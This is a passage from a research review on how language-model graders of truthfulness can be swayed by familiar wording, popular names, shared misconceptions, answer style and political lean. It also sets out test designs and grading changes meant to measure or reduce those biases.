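These three studies forced models to choose between two answers. A grader that prefers the smoother of two false answers might still reject both if it judged them separately. In Chatbot Arena, people also choose answers for being helpful, complete or pleasant to read, so a grader can disagree with them without being wrong about what is true. Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing judgments of truth, but it compared languages rather than familiar and unfamiliar wording within one language.

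A direct test would take a set of true and false claims and word each one in two ways, one easy for the grader to predict and one hard, such as "the treaty ended the war" and "the treaty terminated hostilities." The two versions should be about equally long, and people would have to confirm that they mean the same thing. The grader would then judge one version at a time as true or false.

True claims tend to have lower perplexity than false ones, and comparing a familiar and an unfamiliar wording of the same claim controls for this. If the grader accepts more true and more false claims in the familiar wording, that wording has made it more lenient. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 20% to 30%, an experimenter would need about 290 false claims in each wording, or fewer if the same claims appear in both.

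## Well-known and obscure subjects judged from a model's memory

A model grader without a reference answer or search results must rely on what it learned in training, which covers some subjects far better than others. It could be too generous on well-known subjects, too harsh on obscure ones, or both. Some models also label most statements true whatever the subject, so it helps to measure that bias first.

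### How readily models say "true"

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 100 genuine and 100 fake hotel reviews and asked whether each writer was telling the truth. One prompt was neutral, a second warned that the review might be deceptive, and a third said that half the reviews were deceptive. The table gives results for the first two prompts and the six models in the main comparison. Most of the rates are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of reviews each model called truthful.

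| Model | Neutral prompt: genuine reviews accepted | Neutral prompt: fake reviews accepted | Warning: genuine reviews accepted | Warning: fake reviews accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 75% | 41% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 67% | 74% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 56% | 54% | 53% |
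| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 90% | 80% | 58% |

Over all three prompts, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the genuine reviews and 84% of the fake ones, so its c is −1.52. o3 accepted 74% and 35%, so its c is −0.13. Their d′ values are nearly equal, at 1.07 for GPT-4.1 and 1.03 for o3, which suggests that o3 was more accurate (70% against 57%) because it was less lenient rather than better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. However, GPT-4.1's d′ is only a rough estimate because the model rejected so few genuine reviews.

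Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have less truth bias. On average, these models called 59% of reviews truthful, compared with 71% for the others. But in the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model, R1, had the higher rate (79%, compared with 55% for V3), and three pairs are too few for a general rule. The prompt could matter as much as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was lenient with the neutral prompt (c of about −0.5) and strict after the warning (about +0.6).

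A model can't know from memory whether a stranger enjoyed a hotel, so the test measures how readily it believes people rather than how it uses knowledge. Newer models may also behave differently. Equal leniency on every subject makes a grader's scores too high, but a grader favours one subject over another only if its behaviour changes with the subject.

### What a grader does when it doesn't know

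The "knowledge first" model that Fazio and colleagues tested on people shows how this could happen. As before, k is the chance that the grader knows the answer and g the chance that it says "true" when it doesn't. Without any repetition, the model gives

H = k + (1 − k)g

F = (1 − k)g

Suppose a grader knows the answer for 80% of claims about famous subjects and 20% of claims about obscure ones, and half the claims are true.

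| | Famous subjects: H and F | Famous subjects: share reported true | Obscure subjects: H and F | Obscure subjects: share reported true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader guesses "true" half the time | 90% and 10% | 50% | 60% and 40% | 50% |
| Grader guesses "true" 80% of the time for famous subjects and 10% for obscure ones | 96% and 16% | 56% | 28% and 8% | 18% |

In the second row, the AI system looks 38 points more truthful on famous subjects than on obscure ones. Six of those points come from the grader overrating the system's answers about famous subjects, and 32 come from underrating its answers about obscure ones, where the grader guesses far more often. The grader also accepts fewer falsehoods about obscure subjects, although its memory contains much less about them.

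Metales and colleagues' experiments with repeated news reports are weak evidence of such a pattern. When the prompt contained no report, three of the models they tested accepted false claims that contradicted established facts slightly more often than false claims about invented people. The two sets of claims also differed in other ways, which could explain the gap.

### Rejecting true claims about obscure subjects

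Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) gave models a test called CREATE, which asked them to connect two people or things through a chain of facts, such as films that two actors both appeared in. A model grader, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether each link was true. To check the grader, one of the researchers labelled 346 links by searching the web and found 274 to be true.

The grader accepted 77% of the true links and about 6% of the false ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.86, a d′ of 2.29 and a c of +0.41. The positive c means that it leaned toward rejecting links. About half of the links it rejected were true, and it would have put the share of true links at 62% when the real share was 79%. In the simple model above, these rates would mean that the grader had the answer in memory for 71% of the links and accepted about a fifth of the rest.

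According to Wadhwa and colleagues, the grader erred mainly because it misread some entities and relations and lacked knowledge of little-known ones. For example, it rejected a link between the German musician Thees Uhlmann and Rick McPhail, citing "no verifiable record" of a musician by the latter name. It also rejected a link between the computer scientist Edmund Clarke and one of his doctoral students, citing "no public record" of such a student. But a grader working from memory can't check public records, and its failure to recall a person doesn't establish that no record exists.

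The researchers didn't count errors by popularity, so their results don't show how much harsher the grader was on obscure names. The labels could also understate the problem. If the web search failed to confirm an obscure but true link, the researcher may have labelled it false, and the grader's rejection would then have counted as correct.

GPT-4.1-mini was a less strict grader. It judged the same links with a balanced accuracy of 0.68, and its published scores imply that it accepted about half of the false ones, so a developer can't assume that a model will reject what it doesn't know.

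Claims about obscure subjects are hard to grade even with sources at hand. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopaedia articles that a model had written from memory. The evidence confirmed 94% of the claims near the starting topic. For subjects many links away, it confirmed 56% and contradicted less than 2%, leaving at least 42% unresolved. The model's score on these distant subjects would be 56% if a grader rejected every unresolved claim and at least 98% if it accepted them all.

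Some of the unverifiable claims may well be false, so these figures don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model didn't state more falsehoods about remote subjects. Treating all of those claims as false would also be a mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026), an earlier work on building such encyclopaedias, warns that graders do this unless the prompt forbids it.

### Accepting false claims with well-known names

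The evidence on the opposite error comes from models answering questions rather than grading answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and measured the popularity of each person, place or work by how many Wikipedia language editions had a page on it. Depending on the type of question, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave named something more popular than the right answer.

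These percentages are less striking than they look, because if a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular than the right answer. In practice the share would be higher, because the questions models get wrong tend to have obscure answers. The basketball questions give the clearest sign of a pull towards famous names. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the median popularity was 186 for the city it named and 75 for the right one, and it kept naming the same few cities. For films, the wrong answers were usually less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21.

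Ni and colleagues also measured the models' confidence, the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when Wikipedia articles often mentioned the answer and the subject of the question together. A model might, for example, confidently name a film's producer as its director. After allowing for how popular the answer and the subject each were, the correlations were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. They were weaker but still positive in the other five models.

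The popularity of the film or song had almost no relation to the models' confidence in a wrong answer, with correlations of about 0.1 or less in all six models. For basketball players, the correlation was about 0.16 in the three models tested. If graders rely on the same associations, a famous subject alone shouldn't make them much more lenient. They should be most lenient towards false claims that pair a subject with something people often mention alongside it. This resembles the referential theory of how people judge truth, which holds that a claim feels true if its parts are already linked in memory. Graders may still accept more false claims about famous subjects, because those subjects have more of these associations.

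A grader also has an advantage over a model that must produce an answer, because it sees the proposed name and may remember a fact that rules it out. It is more likely to remember such a fact if the name is famous. In Lee and colleagues' test with substituted reference answers, graders were more likely to go against a wrong reference when it named a famous person. Fame could thus lead a grader to accept a falsehood if it recalls an association, or to reject one if it recalls a conflicting fact.

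### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model may recognise a name but not know the fact in question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, each active on only some kinds of text. They counted a basketball player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

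One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both patterns held across all four kinds of subject.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the smaller model answered questions. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and in one example it also refused a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened this feature.

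These were large interventions, about twice the size of the model's usual internal activity, so on their own they don't show what the features normally do. But when the researchers altered the model so it could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply, so the feature seems to play a part in ordinary refusals too. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

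The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which need that attention to retrieve facts about it. Recognition thus seems to affect both whether the model tries to retrieve a fact and whether it declines to answer. If the model recognizes the name but lacks the fact, it may invent a plausible answer.

In a grader, the same switch could affect g, the chance of saying "true" without knowing. A recognised name might make the grader accept a plausible claim, and an unrecognised name might make it reject one, as with Rick McPhail. This is a conjecture, because Ferrando and colleagues studied answers and refusals. Asking a grader whether it knows the subject may not help, because the smaller Gemma model tended to say "yes" even for unknown names.

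### Truth signals inside models

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. No model's answers included more than 35% of the facts in the reference material. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, included 26%. But a grader only has to recognise a fact, which may be easier than producing it.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models contain more factual knowledge than their output shows. They put about 1,700 questions to three small models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and tested how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. One method was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. The others used the model's output, such as the probability it gave to "true"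 when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe outperformed them all, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

A grader's verdict may therefore not reflect everything the model knows. The gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues don't separate well-known subjects from obscure ones in their main results.

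These internal signals weaken when the wording is unfamiliar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reworded true and false statements while keeping their content the same, for example by adding typos, reversing the word order or translating them. They then measured how well probes still separated true from false, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

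For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form and fell as rewording raised their perplexity. AUC fell fastest when the researchers asked the model whether the statement was true, which is the method closest to grading. Heavy typos could confuse a person too, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the changes were artificial. Translation also lowered AUC without raising perplexity, so perplexity doesn't explain the whole decline.

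Familiar topics were not clearly less affected by rewording. Haller and colleagues compared school and university subjects, using the perplexity of the original questions as a rough guide to how well the training text covered each one. The signal weakened sharply after rewording for American history, a well-covered subject, but held up for electrical engineering despite higher perplexity. History questions tend to be longer, which may explain part of the difference. Because AUC doesn't depend on where a grader sets its threshold, these results measure how well the models separated true from false statements and can't show whether rewording made the models more lenient.

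The signals don't seem to be just a measure of perplexity. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested this with pairs of true and false statements that had similar perplexity, where the false one was often easier to predict. It reports that probes trained on an older set of statements still worked on the new ones.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing unfamiliar content. It compares fictional statements, which models have probably met in training, with newly made-up ones, and measures how often a probe no longer gives its earlier verdict after each kind is introduced. This rate was almost always below 10%. On medical uses and word definitions, it was often higher for the made-up statements than for the fictional ones. Unfamiliar content may therefore make the probe's verdicts slightly less stable.

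### A test with matched claims

To separate leniency from discrimination, an experimenter could take true facts about subjects at several levels of popularity and make half of them false by replacing the right name with another of the same kind and about the same popularity, such as one little-known film director with another. Without this matching, a grader that favoured famous names would seem bad at telling true from false. The experimenter would then compare H and F across the levels of popularity.

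Ni and colleagues' results suggest varying the popularity of the subject and of the answer separately, since an obscure film can have a famous director. The false names should also vary in how often people mention them with the subject.

The experimenter could also ask the grader for each fact in a separate conversation. If recognising a name is enough to make a grader lenient, it should accept more false claims about subjects it recognises but can't answer questions about than about subjects it doesn't recognise. This check could miss facts the grader knows, because Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can fail to produce an answer that its internal activity marks as correct. An "unsure" option would help show whether the grader rejects a claim because it remembers a conflicting fact or because it remembers nothing.

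No published study appears to have run this test. Sorting Wadhwa and colleagues' 346 labelled links by popularity would be an easy first step. The 274 true links could show whether the grader rejected true links more often when the names were obscure. But the grader accepted only about four of the 72 false links, far too few to show whether it was more lenient towards famous names.

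## Common misconceptions and political subjects

Some false claims are better known than the facts that refute them. Many people have heard that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, but far fewer have read how long it really lasts. A grader that trusts familiar claims may accept such a falsehood even on a subject it knows well. Political subjects raise another problem, because a grader may favour one side's claims over the other's on the same topic.

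### A test built from misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions fall into 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to find *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a language model gives because they are likely in its training text. They tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

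The best model tested in "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a graduate student with web access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250. Larger models generally gave fewer true answers than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

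Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in some questions so that they no longer invited a misconception. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these edited questions. For example, GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. The models' errors therefore seem to have come mostly from particular well-known falsehoods rather than from the form of the questions.

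These results are now outdated. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Developers may have trained their models on similar questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model resists misconceptions the benchmark leaves out.

### A grader trained on the answers

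Lin and colleagues judged the models' answers themselves, with the help of reference answers. To spare others this work, they also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false. They trained it on about 6,600 reference answers and 15,500 model answers with human verdicts. They also tested it on the largest model of each family after training it only on the other families' answers, and it matched the human verdicts 90% to 96% of the time.

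It did much worse on longer answers. If we take the human verdicts as the truth, the published match rates and shares of true answers give these results for the largest GPT-3 model under three prompts:

| Prompt | True according to people | True according to GPT-judge | Match | Hit rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with short answers | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.0% | 91% | 3% |
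| Instructions to avoid myths | 58.1% | 57.2% | 94.9% | 95% | 5% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 76% | 26% |

GPT-judge overstated the truthfulness of the blog posts by 8 points because it was poor at telling true posts from false ones (d′ fell from 3.26 with the default prompt to 1.36) and most of the posts were false, which gave it more chances to accept a false post than to reject a true one. It was hardly lenient, with a criterion c of −0.03.

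GPT-judge matched the human verdicts on 89.6% of the graduate student's answers, while a grader that called every answer true would have matched 94%. GPT-judge tended to reject correct answers that were long, qualified or indirect, including the student's explanation of why astronauts feel weightless.

GPT-judge could also be too generous towards unfamiliar falsehoods. When Lin and colleagues made GPT-3's output more random, the model invented things that resembled neither the truth nor a common myth, such as links to websites that don't exist. They warn that GPT-judge would score such answers close to 0.5, although most are false. Familiarity may have made GPT-judge stricter, because it had learned from examples that the well-known myths were false.

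### Misconceptions that the grader shares

GPT-judge's training always included every question in the benchmark, so its match rate doesn't measure how well it would handle a myth it hadn't learned about. Most model graders have no such training on the questions they grade, and they learned from much the same kind of text as the systems they grade. If that text repeats a myth more often than it refutes it, the grader and the system may both have learned the myth, in which case the grader will mark the system's mistake as correct.

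*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers to questions from HELM, a collection of tests for language models. Each judge's own answers served as the key, so it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated models that were more accurate.

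Using a grader from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science problems, and on four of those, they were wrong for the same reason. On one problem, they all made the same assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the answer key's 3,536. The four shared errors came from shared habits of reasoning rather than popular myths, and they affected only about 2% of the problems.

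*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) would class a shared misconception as an error and not a bias, because the grader lacks knowledge rather than reacting to an irrelevant feature such as the answer's length. The distinction is reasonable when the aim is to repair the grader. It matters less for a truthfulness score, because the error consistently favours systems that repeat the misconception over systems that correct it.

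Comparing a grader's labels with human labels won't reveal errors caused by a misconception if the human raters believe it too, and it can lead a developer to choose the less accurate grader. Suppose the raters mislabel 4 of 100 answers because of a misconception. One grader mislabels the same 4 and makes 5 other mistakes, so it matches the raters on 95 answers but is right on only 91. Another grader labels those 4 correctly and also makes 5 mistakes on other answers, so it is right on 95 but matches the raters on only 91.

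If a grader matches a fraction m of human labels and a fraction h of those labels are right, the grader's own accuracy can lie anywhere between m + h − 1 and 1 − |m − h|. Lin and colleagues estimated that people would disagree with their verdicts on 2% to 6% of the questions. If the disagreement were 6% and all of it came from errors in the labels, a grader that matched 96% of the labels could be right 90% to 98% of the time.

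TruthfulQA's labels probably contain few popular myths, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to expose them and gave a source for each question. But a person who checked 100 questions chose a different label on 7. Lin and colleagues attributed about half of these disagreements to the checker's haste. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, so a grader with up-to-date knowledge would lose marks on those questions.

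The same limit applies to newer graders. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a judge built on Google's Gemma 2 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, in every language tested. This agreement is a good reason to let the judge replace one of those raters, but it doesn't show that the raters were right.

### Answers that look true

Even with correct labels, a grader can learn to judge style instead of truth if true and false answers differ in style. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which the creators took as a sign that the models hadn't been exploiting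 the flaw. But the higher scores are weak evidence of this, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five.

The new version has its own clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful clue. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

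A grader that learns from such answers may come to treat a flat "No" as a sign that an answer is true. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues collected 131 questions with the usual styles reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, hedging or extra length. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on 476 pairs chosen to weaken these stylistic clues raised its accuracy to 45.0%. Five of the nine kinds of classifier they tried improved significantly. However, the reversed questions are deliberately misleading, and the change in training made no clear difference on ordinary questions.

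Perplexity alone wouldn't capture this kind of familiar wording. The classifier had learned how corrections of myths are usually worded, and it labeled falsehoods as true when they were worded the same way.

### Political lean in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for a political lean in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. They tested three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. They also trained their own to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of model and four datasets, for twelve combinations. The datasets were TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that language models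 had written.

To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three existing models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, as did 11 of the 12 combinations trained on truthfulness data. If the combinations were independent and equally likely to lean either way, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. However, they aren't independent, because they share base models and all scored the same statements.

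The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from the published regression. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
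| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

These scores have no natural unit and the two kinds of model use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Fulay and colleagues report that the lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. That summary combines the two kinds of model, whose results differed. Climate change had the largest gap in the models trained on preferences, but an unremarkable one in the models trained on truthfulness data, where labour unions had the largest. The lean reversed on the death penalty only in the models trained on truthfulness data. By a rough calculation, the +0.13 for taxation is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

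The models trained on truthfulness data had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and their base models date from 2023. The lean usually grew with size, but these results are weak evidence about newer, much larger graders.

### When a gap is a bias

A difference in scores between two statements is evidence of bias only if the facts support both equally well. Many of the pairs are opinions, such as one that contrasts a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal. Evidence can't show either opinion to be true, so a grader of truthfulness has no reason to prefer one, and a consistent preference across many such pairs would be a political lean.

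Other pairs make factual claims. In one, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning statement is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. Both could be true, or the evidence could favour one of them. If right-leaning statements about climate change more often contradicted established findings, a good grader should give them lower scores. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the statements had the intended political lean, but not how well the evidence supported them. The score gaps therefore combine the effect of political lean with that of any real differences in evidence.

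The source of the lean is also uncertain. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of the TruthfulQA data and less than 1% of the rest, and the lean remained after they removed that content. To see whether style could explain the lean, they also trained a simple model that counts short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the simple facts and falsehoods but not on the other three datasets, so they concluded that style explained little. This is worth checking again because Namjoo and colleagues found clues in both TruthfulQA and the Wikipedia-based claims, and a model that only counts short sequences may miss some of these, such as hedging and answer length.

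A better test would use claims already known to be true or false. On the minimum wage, for example, one false claim could exaggerate its benefits and another its harms, and the test would also need true claims that favor each side. Comparing the grader's hit rate and false acceptance rate for the two sides would then show whether it is lenient towards one side or just better at judging that side's claims.

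### Congenial claims and familiar claims

People, too, tend to accept claims more readily when the claims suit their politics. Fulay and colleagues cite research on differences between political groups in susceptibility to misinformation and trust in science. These differences don't by themselves show that individuals favour their own side, because one group may encounter more false claims than another.

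Familiarity with the claims themselves can explain a preference between two claims about the same topic, which familiarity with the topic can't. Partisans presumably hear their own side's claims more often. Suppose a rater has already heard half of the claims that suit her politics and a tenth of those that don't, and that having heard a claim makes her 15 percentage points more likely to accept it, as in McLennan's second experiment. Her acceptance rate will be 6 percentage points higher for her own side's claims, even if she has no preference for that side.

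An experimenter could separate the two effects by writing new claims for each side and repeating only some of them. If people still favour their own side among claims they haven't seen before, repetition doesn't fully explain the preference. It would be harder to rule out the influence of what they already know, because, according to the referential theory, a committed partisan's memory holds many links that could make one side's new claims seem true.

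Familiarity may also explain some of the gap between the reward models' scores for the two political sides. The statements in each of Fulay and colleagues' pairs are on the same topic, but one side's claims may be more common in the models' training text, or closer to its usual wording. Measuring the gap on pairs whose statements have about the same perplexity for the base model would show how much of it familiar wording can explain.

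## Changing what graders are asked and what they may look up

A developer who suspects that familiarity sways a grader can change the question, the instructions or the evidence without replacing the grader. Some of these changes only reveal leniency. Others make the grader accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, especially about obscure subjects, and so can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics.

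### Probabilities for a claim and its negation

One change is to ask graders for the probability of each claim instead of which of two claims is more likely. Fox and Levav's election study suggests that this weakens the preference for familiar events, but a grader can still report 80% after thinking only of reasons to believe the claim.

Asking about the negation can expose this. Suppose a grader gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and, in a separate conversation, gives its negation 0.5. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3.

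The excess doesn't show which statement the grader overrates, so any correction has to assume how the error is divided between them. If the grader overrates both by 0.15, the claim's probability should be 0.65. It should be 0.5 if all the error is in the claim, and 0.8 if all the error is in the negation. Dividing both numbers by 1.3 gives the claim 0.62. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) mentions DiNCo, a method that rescales a model's confidence in incompatible claims in a similar way.

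The check also works with true-or-false verdicts, and it needs no answer key. If a test includes the negation of every claim, exactly half of its statements are true on every topic, however reliable the AI system is. A grader that accepts more than half is lenient. The grader in the first worked example would accept 65% of the statements on familiar topics and 45% on unfamiliar ones, and differences in the AI system's reliability could not explain that gap.

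This assumes that the grader treats negations like any other statement, but it may have learned to favor statements containing "not" from answers like those in TruthfulQA. Pairs such as "the bridge opened before 1900" and "the bridge opened in 1900 or later" avoid the problem. Grading each statement in a separate conversation also helps, because a grader that sees both may adjust its second answer to fit the first.

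A coherent grader can still be wrong. If it gives 0.9 to the false claim that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds and 0.1 to the negation, its probabilities still sum to 1. Jhang had models state probabilities for three options that covered every possibility, then rescaled the numbers to total 100%. This improved one measure of error but brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

The check will probably catch less as models become more coherent. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5's judgments broke the rules of probability 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people's.

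### Several estimates from one grader

The average of several guesses from the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tested whether this also holds for language models by asking for five probability estimates in one response, each with a weight, and taking their weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model's direct answer was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%.

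The main experiments covered five kinds of bias, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Of 45 tests Jhang registered in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. After learning that an event had happened, the model gpt-oss-120b gave that event a probability further below 100% when it had to give five estimates than when it gave one.

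In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. When Jhang averaged the same answers with and without their weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points. The increase therefore came from asking for weights, not from using them in the average.

Jhang didn't test truth grading or familiarity, so the results apply here only by analogy. All five estimates come from one response, so a mistaken memory will probably affect them all. If asking for several numbers also pulls a model's estimates below 100% on questions it can already answer correctly, the format could harm grading most on the subjects a grader is most familiar with.

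### Accuracy instructions and warnings

Judging a claim's truth at first sight seems to protect people from the illusory truth effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about products from invented brands, then had them rate the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. In the first experiment, 527 people only read the initial statements, and later rated them as truer than the new ones. In the second, people judged whether each statement was true when they first saw it, and later rated the repeated statements no truer than the new ones. Some statements were labelled as advertising and others as scientific findings, and both results held whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the total.

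The timing of the instruction matters. Everyone in these experiments judged truth at the end, but only the people who had also judged it at the start did not show the effect. Telling raters to concentrate on accuracy may therefore come too late if they have already read the claims for another purpose. A rater who scores an answer for clarity, then style, then truth has already read it twice without judging whether it is true. Asking about truth first would be closer to what Bell and colleagues tested.

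No instruction can change how a rater first read a claim years ago. The original 1977 experiment suggests that an early focus on accuracy may not be fully reliable even within a single grading job. Bell and colleagues also used invented brands, so their results can't show whether this focus helps people tell true claims from false ones.

Bell and colleagues also review studies of warnings, which have had mixed results. Labelling headlines as disputed by fact-checkers did not fully remove the effect of repetition (Pennycook and colleagues, 2018). Jalbert and colleagues (2020) reduced the effect substantially by warning people that many of the statements they saw in the first phase were false. When Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) told people that all the earlier statements were false, people treated ease of processing as a sign of falsehood. Raters who believed such a warning would reject true statements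 that were familiar to them.

A general warning can fail in a different way, by making a grader stricter on every topic without changing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Suppose a warning raises the criterion c by 0.5 for the grader in the worked example. If half the claims are true, the grader's share of "true" verdicts falls from 65% to 50% on familiar topics and from 45% to 30% on unfamiliar ones, so the gap stays at 20 points.

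Warnings may also make a grader less accurate. In Barkett and colleagues' hotel-review test, the warning that made Claude 3.7 Sonnet stricter also lowered its d′, calculated from the published rates, from about 1.2 to 0.6.

### An "unable to verify" verdict

A third verdict, "unable to verify", spares a grader from guessing when it doesn't know, but leaves the developer to decide how to count it. In this invented example, a grader checks 100 claims on each kind of topic:

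| | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 80 | 40 |
| Refuted | 10 | 5 |
| Unable to verify | 10 | 55 |
| Score if unverified claims are left out | 89% | 89% |
| Score if they count as false | 80% | 40% |
| Score if they count as true | 90% | 95% |

The same verdicts make the AI system look equally truthful on both kinds of topic if unverified claims are left out, half as truthful on unfamiliar topics if they are counted as false, and slightly more truthful there if they are counted as true. Leaving them out assumes that they are true as often as the rest. That may well be wrong, because a search finds nothing for an invented fact and often finds nothing for an obscure truth. Publishing the share of true claims under all three methods lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice. A developer can also narrow the range by having specialists check a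 sample of the unverified claims.

The "unable to verify" verdict helps only if graders use it whenever they can't verify a claim. A rater who half remembers a subject may feel sure enough to answer "true" and save "unable to verify" for names she doesn't recognize. Her guesses would then still favor familiar topics.

### Crediting only what the grader can verify

A stricter rule treats acceptance and rejection differently. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses such a rule in NameRank, a measure of how widely language models recognise a person or thing. Li and Shi asked 36 models about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects. A model grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, decided whether each response contained at least one specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the question.

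The grader had a short reference profile of each subject and could also use its own memory. It could reject a statement based on any information from either source, but it could credit one only after verifying it from the profile or reliable knowledge. For subjects such as competition medallists and people who wrote minor papers, Li and Shi let it credit only facts in the profile or major, widely documented achievements.

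This rule works well against invention. Li and Shi ran made-up people and tools through the same procedure, and these got recognition scores of 0.02 or less. Made-up papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper contains.

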